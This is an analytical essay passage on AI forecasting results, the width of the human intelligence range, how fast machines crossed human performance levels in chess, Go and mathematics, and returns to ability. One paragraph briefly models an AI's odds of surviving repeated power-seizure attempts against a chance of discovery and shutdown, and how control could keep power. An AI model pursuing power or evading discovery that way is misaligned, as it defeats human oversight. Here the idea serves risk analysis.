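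Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by giving its professional forecasters and the AI systems the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score per question of a team of top bots against a team of professionals. A score of zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
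|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place in the separate Metaculus Cup on 20 August. He works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had doubted that language models could compete.

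AI has caught up with the best humans without clearly passing them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. It may not hold for long, because the bots closed nearly all of a large gap in about a year. The results so far can't show whether a system that has only just caught up will stop there or keep improving.

There may be little room left to improve forecasts on some questions. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 human and AI forecasters and found none that demonstrably beat that price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Perhaps the price already reflects nearly everything anyone could know, or perhaps no forecaster has yet been good enough to improve on it.

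Daniel Reeves expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting. In 2010 he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat very simple statistical models by only about 3 percent on sports and 6 percent on film revenues. Alexander replies that sports leagues are unusually hard to predict because their organisers keep the teams equal. He compares Brier scores, which average the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Markets beat a constant 50-50 guess by 0.04 on sports, while Metaculus professionals beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions.

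Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70 percent, but by "far" he means a modest margin. By his rough estimates, if a market gives a 50 percent chance to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would on average assign it between 54 and 62 percent.

Alexander and Reeves also disagree about what a plateau in AI forecasting would mean. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) treats forecasting as a test case, where a stall at the level of top humans would suggest that AI may also stall in persuasion and research. Reeves, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, compares this to arguing that superintelligence is no big deal because it can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He expects AI to far surpass humans at most things, but not at forecasting. Reeves has the stronger argument, because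 irreducible error is a property of the thing being predicted, so a low limit on how well AI can predict elections isn't evidence of a low limit on how well it can design medicines.

Planners also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if somebody takes a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions about a year ago, and that experts think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters. AI may therefore be worse at planning than its parity on ordinary questions suggests.

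### Ways around chance

Chance limits prediction more than it limits action, because an able agent can often arrange to depend on it less.

A more able agent can pursue its goal in a way that depends more on skill. A strong player could challenge a rival to chess instead of backgammon, and an AI that wanted money could write software instead of betting on elections. This helps a great deal when there are many ways to reach a goal. But opponents also make choices, and the weaker side usually gains from more randomness. If a less able investor from the earlier example invests cautiously, with an SD of 1, he has a 24 percent chance of beating an able one in a given year. Gambling raises that chance to 38 percent. There are also few ways to gain some kinds of power. Becoming president of a stable democracy, for example, requires winning an election or attempting something much riskier.

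An agent can also try many times, so a small edge adds up, as it does over 1,001 games. AI is well suited to this. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and would have taken a human team weeks. The founder of one start-up told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The founder said the AI could not do this again because it had already taken the easy money.

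An agent can also keep trying only if it survives its failures. If each attempt at seizing power carries a 10 percent chance of discovery and shutdown, an agent has only a 12 percent chance of getting through 20 attempts. A thousand copies of one system don't amount to a thousand independent attempts, since they may all make the same mistake.

The most effective way to deal with chance is to control an outcome instead of predicting it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. An agent that can keep watching and adjusting needs to predict only the near future, so chaos in the brain might be less of an obstacle to manipulating people than it appears. The philosopher Carissa Véliz points out in Harford's article that nobody can be certain where a person will be tomorrow without forcing them to be there.

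*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to the music experiment, shows how this can work. The researchers ran another online market, with 12,207 participants, and showed some of them download counts that inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The researchers didn't have to predict which songs the crowd would choose to change its choice, but they could do this because they ran the website. A thermostat likewise needs a boiler, and an agent with no influence over people or institutions has nothing to adjust. Control is therefore a better explanation of how a superintelligence might keep and extend power than of how it would first get it.

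## What it means to call the human range narrow

Premise 3 of the reply is that humans span only a small part of the scale of possible ability. Its defenders usually have in mind a particular diagram, which has no units.

### Einstein and the village idiot

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a horizontal line. He writes that people in everyday life imagine it running from the village idiot on the left to Einstein on the right. His own version places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein, in that order, near the left end, and continues a long way to the right.

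His reason is that human brains share a design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their genes perhaps differ in a few minor ways. The "brain-design-distance" between them is therefore tiny compared with the distance from the village idiot to a chimpanzee.

Yudkowsky reports Carl Shulman's observation that some academics seem to space the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and the college professor evenly along the line. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that "Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky attributes the disagreement to culture, since he had been reading about computers the size of Jupiter from the age of twelve, though he admits that this is generalizing from fiction. The two men may instead have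 been using different scales. If Hofstadter was thinking of physics and Yudkowsky of anatomy, both could be right.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* summarises him as suggesting that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. This is a claim about the gap above humans, whereas Yudkowsky's argument from brains is about the gap *below* them. Premise 3 depends on Bostrom's version, which the anatomy that humans share does not support. His version is also partly true by definition, because a superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans, but the claim that such a system is possible needs evidence.

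Bostrom also thinks a human-centred scale could hide progress in AI. *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, says that people who see every system below human level as simply "stupid" may overestimate how hard such systems are to improve. A commenter in the group replies that this explains how people could overlook fast progress but gives no reason to expect it.

### Four ways to measure the distance

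The human range is narrow or wide only relative to a chosen scale. Four scales follow, with rough positions for a chimpanzee, an average adult and a top expert on each.

| Scale | Chimpanzee | Average adult | Top expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain design (volume) | 275–500 cm³ | roughly 1,050–1,500 cm³ | about the same |
| Effort needed to build such a mind | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Performance (chess rating) | cannot play | 800 for a beginner | 2,800 |
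| Effect on the world | slight | large, as a member of a society | sometimes enormous |

Brain volume is a crude proxy for brain design, but it can be measured in physical units. The volumes in the table come from Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, and the human ones are from a sample of 46 American men. The largest brain exceeded the smallest by 450 cm³. Alexander calls this about the same as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's, but that gap is somewhat larger, at 550 to 775 cm³, depending on the chimpanzee. The human range looks even smaller as a ratio. The largest human brain was 1.4 times the size of the smallest, while the smallest was two to four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

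Differences and ratios can give opposite answers. The encephalization quotient compares an animal's brain size with its body size, and Alexander gives scores of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Chimpanzees are closer to mice by subtraction (2 points from mice, 5 from humans) but closer to humans by division (a factor of 5 from mice, 3 from humans). Nobody, including Alexander, knows which to use, because nobody knows how either number translates into intelligence.

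Neither measure would pick out Einstein, whose brain weighed about 1,230 grams, slightly less than the average man's. Yudkowsky's list of parts doesn't separate humans from chimpanzees either, since chimpanzees have all three. He is probably right that human brains are similar in design, but nobody has turned "brain-design-distance" into a measurement.

*The range of human intelligence*, Katja Grace's AI Impacts article against the diagram, distinguishes performance from "development effort", the difficulty of building a machine that performs at a given level. Evolution offers a rough comparison for development effort. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, while the differences among living people arose within a species only a few hundred thousand years old. This might suggest that engineers who could build a machine as capable as the village idiot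 would need little more work to build one as capable as Einstein.

AI Impacts argues that differences in ability between people don't show that the brain was easy to design. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people would differ however hard the design was. AI Impacts notes that "you can often make a machine worse by breaking a random piece", but adding a random piece won't necessarily make it better. On this view, a less able person may have a slightly damaged version of Einstein's design. In the extreme case, a brain-dead patient's brain can have much the same architecture as a healthy one, but building the equivalent of a dead brain wouldn't show that engineers were close to building a living one.

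Getting from one design to a similar one can therefore take a lot of effort. The number of years machines took to go from beginner to champion is better evidence of that effort, and "How long machines took to pass through the human range" covers it.

Measured by performance, the width of the human range depends on the task. In chess, the 2,000 Elo points between a beginner and the world champion correspond to odds of 100,000 to 1 in a single game. In copying, most of the gap is between species. Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010) compared toddlers with apes on several tasks they could learn by watching someone else, and reported the result in their title, *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes*. Presumably almost any adult could do what those toddlers did, and Einstein could hardly have done it much better.

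Counting the trials that different animals need to learn the same task might give a fairer comparison. In 1961, Irwin Bernstein tested apes and monkeys on picking the odd object out of a group in which the other objects were similar but not identical. *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys* (Thomas and Frost, 1983) reports that the apes needed 530 to 640 trials and the monkeys 940 to 2,060. It gives no figures for people, so the human range can't be compared with these numbers.

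Even the comparison between apes and monkeys is hard to interpret. Thomas and Frost trained four squirrel monkeys to pick the odd one out of three cylinders that differed only in size. The monkeys took 13 trials on average when the difference was fairly large, and 109 with a different set in which it was small. If the visibility of a cue can change the count eightfold in the same animals, a twofold difference between species may have little to do with intelligence. Thomas describes a stricter view, that a species has the capacity a task tests if it can learn the task at all, however many trials it needs. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, is more hopeful about comparing distantly related species, and defends the practice against critics who argue that each species' way of learning is an adaptation to its own niche.

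The difficulty of a test also affects how far apart people appear. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. A chimpanzee would also score zero, so the test would not distinguish it from many mathematics students. On a test of naming everyday objects, the chimpanzee would come last and Einstein would score about the same as nearly everyone else. Either Hofstadter's view or Yudkowsky's could therefore be supported by choosing a suitable test.

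Differences in chess and mathematical skill may also exaggerate how much brains differ. A brain solves hard equations to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a block-building game. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks, and it does only a couple of sums a second, however fast the computer is. If people play chess in a similarly roundabout way, a champion may just be using more of the computing power that everybody's brain has.

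Simple capacities seem to vary less than achievements. In 1935, David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, compared the best and worst in a thousand people on traits with real units, such as running speed. The best were often only two or three times as good as the worst. This narrow range is compatible with the tenfold gaps in output that Shockley found among scientists, because small advantages multiply when a job depends on several abilities.

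The fourth scale is effect on the world. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to the ingenuity of human brains. Chimpanzees are close to zero on this scale. But humans are dominant as a species, and an average adult alone in a forest might have little more effect on the world than a chimpanzee. The effect of an expert, such as a star scientist or fighter pilot, also depends on luck and other people's work.

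The choice of scale affects which comparison people use for AI. Bostrom expects the gap between a superintelligence and humans to be like the gap between a human and a mouse, not the gap between Einstein and the rest of us. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, quotes a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to this. The mouse comparison sounds far more alarming, but much of humans' advantage in power over mice comes from civilisation. "Thresholds and ceilings in the value of intelligence" covers what the step from chimpanzee to human implies about power.

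### Why IQ can't settle it

An IQ score is a rank, so equal differences in IQ may not be equal distances on the human part of the line. Test makers order people by their results and then assign scores so that the ranks fit a bell curve. If the village idiot scores 70 and a genius 145, they are 75 points, or 5 SDs, apart, but the 15 points from 100 to 115 need not represent the same amount of ability as the 15 points from 130 to 145.

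Suppose somebody discovered a true unit of ability and set the average person at 1. The table shows a possible narrow world, where each SD of IQ adds 0.1 to ability, and a possible wide world, where each SD multiplies ability by 1.5.

| IQ | Ability in the narrow world | Ability in the wide world |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 115 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 130 | 1.2 | 2.25 |
| 145 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

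In the narrow world the genius has 1.6 times the ability of the person with an IQ of 70, and in the wide world almost eight times. But people rank in the same order in both worlds, so their IQ scores would be exactly the same, and no amount of IQ data could show which world we live in.

Correlations between IQ and income or patents show how much an outcome changes as people move up the ranks, which matters for returns to ability, but they don't show how much ability separates one rank from the next.

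### The space below

AI Impacts argues that the human range is large relative to the space *below* it, measured by performance on tasks that people care about. Human performance on most tasks goes down to zero, because some people are in comas. Grace's impression is that people are spread out between zero and the world champion, with no gap separating a few incapacitated people from the rest. At the other end, the best are often many times better than the mediocre. Besides Shockley's scientists, she mentions programmers, who supposedly differ tenfold in productivity, though people dispute this.

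The comatose patients add little evidence, since counting them would give humans a wide range at everything. The gaps between mediocre and excellent people are more persuasive. But, as AI Impacts acknowledges, some of the difference may come from training or from traits that aren't cognitive, and it isn't clear how common such large gaps are.

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he read Grace's, and he suggests reconciling them with a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far cleverer than any chimpanzee, as Yudkowsky insists, but the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is 150 points, five times the gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot. The numbers are invented, and Alexander finds it shocking that they might be roughly right. They do show that humans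 can be far above apes and still differ enormously from each other.

### Runners with the same design

Yudkowsky argues that because human brains are similar, human minds must be close together on his line. AI Impacts tests that kind of inference on runners, whose bodies all share one design. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. A shared design therefore doesn't guarantee similar performance, and we would need another reason to expect it from brains.

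A factor of two can be wide or narrow, depending on what else is on the scale. The men's world record for 100 metres is an average of 38 kilometres an hour, and a runner half as fast averages 19. A cheetah can reach about 100, and an airliner cruises at about 900. Human running speeds, from a standstill to the record, fill a scale that ends at the fastest runner but only about 4 percent of one that ends at the airliner.

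Grace's case has the same limit. As AI Impacts acknowledges, the argument doesn't address how far above human level the space of possible intelligence extends, which is the subject of Premise 3. Suppose that Alexander's invented scores are correct. Humans then span more than 70 percent of the scale if the highest score any mind could reach is 210, but less than 1 percent if it is 20,000. Everything Grace writes about the space below humans would be equally true in both cases. AI Impacts therefore goes too far when it adds that machines' slow progress through human levels counts against humans being a narrow band "within the range of possible AI capabilities", because slow progress up to 200 can't show where the scale ends.

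### Evidence about the space above

Defenders of premise 3 therefore need reasons to think the line continues far beyond Einstein. Yudkowsky fills the right-hand side of his diagram with fictional computers and gods, but in *My Childhood Role Model* he also argues that the human brain is badly suited to intellectual work, since it must use its full power, with trillions of synapses firing, to multiply two three-digit numbers. If an important insight takes five minutes, a mind that worked without interruption for 16 hours a day could have 5,760 a month, far more than any scientist has.

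The arithmetic example is good evidence that better-than-human performance is possible in tasks evolution never prepared people for, but it applies less easily to power. Yudkowsky says people evolved to hunt deer and then argue cleverly that they deserved more of the meat, and he guesses that the arguing needed most of the brainpower. If so, selection has been stronger for persuasion than for physics, and the best human persuaders may be closer to the limit than the best human physicists are.

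Bostrom has a different reason. In Brundage's summary, he regards humans as the dumbest animals capable of building a global community, not as the pinnacle of evolution. This seems plausible, since a species would start building a civilisation as soon as it was clever enough, and it would be a coincidence if evolution could barely improve its brain after that. But the argument shows only that humans are near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, and the maximum could be slightly higher or much higher.

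Genetics allows a rough estimate of how narrow the human range is. Alexander reports a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that one kind of genetic engineering, taken to its limit, could produce people "a hundred standard deviations above average" in intelligence. A toy model shows how such a figure can arise. Suppose 10,000 genetic variants each raise ability by the same small amount, and everyone has a 50 percent chance of carrying each one. The average person then carries 5,000, with a standard deviation (SD) of 50, and someone who carried all 10,000 would be 100 SDs above the mean. Among eight billion people, hardly anybody would be more than about 6 SDs from the mean, so humanity would occupy about 12 of the scale's 200 SDs, or 6 percent.

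This argument supports premise 3 much better than the shared anatomy of human brains does, because it concerns the space above the human range and doesn't depend on Jupiter-sized computers. Its weak point is the assumption that the variants keep adding the same amount. Geneticists can test this only in people who exist, all of whom are within a few SDs of the mean, and the effects could shrink or interfere with one another long before anyone reached 100 SDs. IQ can't measure ability that far out, because it is based on ranks and nobody ranks that high.

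A wide human range might even be a reason to expect more room above it. Alexander points out that if humans are as far beyond chimpanzees as the Zoological IQ suggests, evolution covered an enormous distance in a short time, so intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but which engineers could make much bigger by adding more hydrogen. He also notes that chess programs and self-driving cars hadn't progressed this way, because each improvement took a lot of work.

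## How long machines took to pass through the human range

If the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side on Yudkowsky's line, a machine that reaches the first should soon reach the second. Scott Alexander gave an extreme example in his 2017 essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, writing that, for all anyone knew, AI could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

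We can count the years between machines' first beginner-level game of chess and their victory over the world champion, even though nobody can measure the distance between two minds. The LessWrong discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* points out that the width of the human range has practical importance because it affects how long people would have between useful AI and dangerous AI.

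### Decades in the human range

Chess has the best records. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program, from 1957, was about as good as a human beginner, with an Elo rating of around 800. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest human rating of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Programs therefore took 49 years to cross the human range, gaining an average of 43 points a year.

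AI Impacts has done similar exercises for other tasks.

| Task | Around beginner level | Around the best humans | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | no data (near expert level in 1996) | 2016 | 20 for the last stretch |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

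AI Impacts had earlier estimated that machines took about 40 years to pass through the human range in chess, 40 in draughts and 25 in Go. Backgammon took about two decades, according to *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015). Most of these took far longer than the prediction suggests.

### Where to start and stop the clock

The length of a crossing depends on which human counts as the bottom of the range and which achievement counts as passing the top. In chess, many people would choose 1997 as the end date, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Counting from 1957, that gives 40 years. AI Impacts uses a later end date, based on ratings, because winning one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player. The start date is less certain, because the 1957 rating comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source, and another graph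 shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950.

Go is the most extreme case. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, by Alexander's account, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. So programs crossed the human range in about six months if the range starts at the weakest professional. Grace (2020) estimates more than 30 years in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, which starts the range at beginners.

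*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, by AI Impacts, measures the crossing from 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a draughts program on television. Nobody knows how well the program played. The paper relies partly on a report that IBM's share price rose after the company showed the program to shareholders, which is weak evidence of how well it played. The period ends in 1994, when the program Chinook became champion because Marion Tinsley, the best player in the world, fell ill after six drawn games.

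StarCraft, a video game of fast-moving battles, was released in 1998. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses that year as the start date because people who write StarCraft programs thought a beginner-level one had been possible since the game's release. The end date comes from the sequel, StarCraft II, in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who ranked about 13th in that year's championship series. AlphaStar would compare less well with humans if it could give commands only as fast as a human can.

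The medical example covers only the top of the range. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye, which doctors diagnose from photographs. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, reports that eye doctors catch 82 percent of cases on average and correctly clear 95 percent of healthy eyes. The first automated system, in 1996, scored 88 and 84 percent on the same two measures, so it was already close to the experts. Google's 2016 system scored 97.5 and 93 percent. Johnson says the crossing took about ten years, although these two systems are 20 years apart. Progress was also uneven, as a 2007 system scored worse than the 1996 one on both measures, though on different photographs.

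The date when a program entered the human range is often missing. The project *AI Performance on Human Tasks* tried to time programs' passage through that range but found that developers had tested some of them only against experts.

The start date for the fast crossing in the table also rests on weak evidence. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) takes its beginner level from five staff and friends, who tried to name the objects in photographs from a standard collection. The median person was right 81 percent of the time with five guesses per picture, and a program first beat that in 2012. In 2015 another program made fewer errors (4.5 percent) than the better of two people who had practised (5.1 percent). Few people practise this task seriously, so nobody knows how good a human champion would be. Still, the case shows that crossings don't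 always take decades.

### Mathematics since 2021

Language models have moved through human levels of mathematics much faster than programs did in chess. For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The best language model they tested got 6.9 percent right. They also gave 20 problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved eight, while one with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) solved 18 and missed the other two through arithmetic slips.

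Making the models bigger hardly helped. If the trend that Hendrycks and colleagues observed continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to match the student who disliked mathematics. That is roughly 6 × 10²³ times as many as GPT-3, the largest model they tested. They concluded that large improvements would need new algorithms.

According to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, two Google DeepMind systems reached silver-medal level at the IMO in July 2024, partly by using specialised software for geometry and formal proofs. Published methods were far behind. That November, *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) reported that the leading peer-reviewed method had proved only one of the 20 IMO problems in a standard test, an easy one from 1959.

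In July 2025 a model from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. OpenAI's was a general-purpose model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The top twelfth of contestants get gold, and *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) notes that 11 of the 34 Fields medallists since 1990 had won gold at the Olympiad as teenagers. In July 2026 systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got perfect scores, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026).

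AI systems moved into mathematical research within months. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved several open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but these were mostly minor, and one turned out to be an old question from a Chinese team-selection test. In February eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their current work, and the best AI systems proved five or six. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians thought this result worthy of a top journal.

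On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement published on the Lean community blog the next day, certified the proof as correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately confirmed the proof and an extension of the result to a wider family of functions.

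In March 2021 the best model was well below the weakest of the six students, so machines took at most five years and eight months to get from there to the Riemann proof. Chess took almost nine times as long, and StarCraft about three and a half times as long.

This way of timing the crossing has problems at both ends. University students are not at the bottom of the human range, and many adults who have forgotten their algebra might have scored no better than the 2021 models. Even if the crossing began in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, it took less than eight years. At the other end, Alpöge and Claude worked together, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. If the crossing ended instead with the unit-distance result, which Liu credits to the model, it was six months shorter.

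Deciding which machines to count is harder. The period measured for chess spans many different programs, from the first complete one in 1957 to Rybka in 2006. A footnote in the LessWrong discussion uses the same rule. It doesn't count the few hours in which AlphaZero taught itself chess as a crossing of the human range, because other programs had reached beginner level decades before. By that rule, older mathematical software should count too. In 1996 the program EQP settled a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. But EQP searched for proofs of equations and could not have taken a school exam, so it had no clear place on a scale from weak students to great mathematicians. For a single system that handles both school problems and research, five to eight years is a fair estimate.

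### Why the games took so long

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) attributes the wide spread of human ability to harmful mutations, which leave people with more or less damaged versions of the same design. Grace compares people to rocket cars that look alike, although some barely crawl. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. But an inventor whose first car has just matched the slowest rocket car could be two centuries away from building a fast one.

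This explanation removes one reason to expect a fast crossing, but it doesn't imply any particular duration, so it is compatible with both 49 years in chess and six in mathematics. Alexander also thinks it leaves the main puzzle unsolved. Whatever mutations do, he would still expect a far bigger gap between a mouse and an average person than between an average person and Einstein.

One of Grace's readers asked whether computers might quickly become better versions of a design they already had. She replied that it would be strange for engineers to have a good design and only broken versions of it. Language models may be a partial exception. Liu describes a program, Rethlas, in which one AI agent writes a proof and another, which hasn't seen the first one's reasoning, looks for mistakes. GPT-5.5 Pro on its own gave a wrong proof of a result about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas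 produced a correct one in 44 minutes. The model seems to have had an ability that ordinary use didn't bring out, rather like a rocket car with a faulty tank. (Liu works with Rethlas's developers and selected the examples, so they can't show how common this is.)

Another explanation is that the human range in chess is wide because people differ in training. A commenter under AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* compares chess players to a neural network before and after its developers train it on British history. The two versions would score very differently on a history test, but nobody would conclude that they differed much in general intelligence. On this view, board games are a special case, and AI should pass through the human range of *general* intelligence much faster.

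Mathematics isn't a clean test of this, because it also takes people years of training. If heavily trained skills always took machines decades, mathematics should have been as slow as chess. Language models may have been faster because they can train too. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a small model given extra practice on mathematical exercises did about as well as a model 130 times its size that had no extra practice. The language-model record therefore supports the idea that training matters a great deal, but counts against the idea that machines must take a long time to cross a range that training has widened.

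Grace also suggested in 2015 that the algorithms humans use to think might gain more from extra hardware than chess programs did. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. For humans, she assumed a correlation of about 1/3 between brain size and intelligence. The SD of brain size is about 10 percent, so doubling brain size is an increase of about 7 SDs on a logarithmic scale, which would correspond to about 2 SDs of intelligence. She estimated, very roughly, that this gain in intelligence would be worth 300 Elo points.

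If hardware doubles every 18 months, a gain of 2,000 points takes 50 to 100 years at the rate per doubling for chess programs and ten years at the rate for brains. Language models have improved at a pace closer to the second figure. But the rate for brains comes from extrapolating a correlation among ordinary people to a brain twice the normal size, and the 2021 results showed very little gain from size alone. Better training methods must therefore explain much of the progress.

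The language-model record best supports the last explanation, that machines' abilities are uneven. In 2017 Alexander thought that self-driving cars already had better reflexes than people but coped badly with ice or animals on the road. A machine that is superhuman at some parts of a task and very bad at others can have an average score within the human range for a long time. Even after Deep Blue, people found strategies that exploited chess computers' weaknesses, and human-computer teams could beat a human or a computer playing alone.

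Liu writes that AI's ability still varies between problems and between areas of mathematics. In one case, three leading models reviewed a number theory paper for 12 rounds and missed an error that a specialised checking program running on an older model then found. Research also involves proposing conjectures, understanding why a proof works and explaining it to others, and an IMO score measures none of these.

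AI can cross the human range quickly in each skill a job needs but take much longer to cross it in all of them, if it starts on them at different times. Suppose a job needs ten skills and AI takes five years to cross the human range in each, but starts on only one new skill a year. The last crossing ends 14 years after the first began. Grace made a similar point in 2015, writing that combining many gradual improvements would probably not produce a sudden one. The estimate of five to eight years for mathematics may therefore be too short for everything a mathematician does, let alone everything Einstein or a politician does. Alexander himself questions this explanation, because he sees no reason why the average should fall within the human range so often.

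### Distance, effort and the space above

The time machines take to cross the human range is the width of the range divided by their speed of progress, which depends on how many people are working on the problem and how much computing power they have. If a crossing takes 100 units of effort, a field that supplies two units a year needs 50 years, and a field that supplies 20 needs five. Mathematics has recently received a great deal of effort. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that came from a model's attempts at about 4,000 problems.

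The crossing in mathematics, from March 2021 to November 2026, took about 7.5 percent of the time since the first draughts program ran in 1951, which defenders of a narrow range could cite as support. But if the effort going into AI has doubled every two years since 1951, the same period contains about 86 percent of all the effort ever made, and the human range looks very wide when measured by effort. Nobody has measured the effort well enough to say which picture is closer to the truth, and any division between general AI research and work on mathematics would be arbitrary.

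For forecasting, the date when machines passed through the human range may matter more than how far they had to improve. Mathematics is a better guide than chess to how long AI will remain roughly as capable as humans at a new task, because the new task will probably get today's methods and budgets. AI Impacts notes that past crossing times would be a poor guide if AI began to drive its own improvement, since progress would then happen differently.

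The time machines took to cross the human range doesn't show how far the scale extends above it. Draughts programs took 38 years to cross and chess programs took 49. Draughts had a ceiling not far above the human range, and in 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. In chess, the top program's rating rose by another 656 points between 2006 and 2020, slightly faster than its earlier average, and AI Impacts knows of no upper limit. Programs crossed the human range on the photograph test in only three years, but a program that makes errors on 4.5 percent of pictures can improve by at most 4.5 percentage points. The Riemann proof shows that mathematics extends beyond what people had managed on their own, and it would show this even if the crossing had taken fifty years.

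## Thresholds and ceilings in the value of intelligence

Premise 4 of the reply is that returns to ability may jump at thresholds. Many critics instead expect a ceiling, with little to gain beyond the level of the best humans. The two sides disagree about the shape of the curve relating ability to returns above the human range, where there is little data, and very different curves can look alike within that range.

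### Four shapes

On a graph of some outcome, such as discoveries or power, against ability, a straight line means that every extra unit of ability adds the same amount. If the line flattens, each unit adds less than the one before, and the outcome reaches a ceiling when further units add nothing. If the line steepens, each unit adds more than the one before. If it has a step, extra ability adds almost nothing over a long range, then a great deal around a threshold.

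Human intelligence covers only a short part of the graph of intelligence against its value, and that part may not show the shape of the whole. A flat stretch could mean that value has reached a ceiling, or that it will rise again at a higher threshold. For income and mathematics, the human part of the graph doesn't seem to be flat even among the very able, but nobody has plotted it for power over other people.

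### The logistic model

A simple model shows how flat stretches can arise. Every task has a difficulty, every person has an ability on the same scale, and the difference between them fixes the person's chance of solving the task:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

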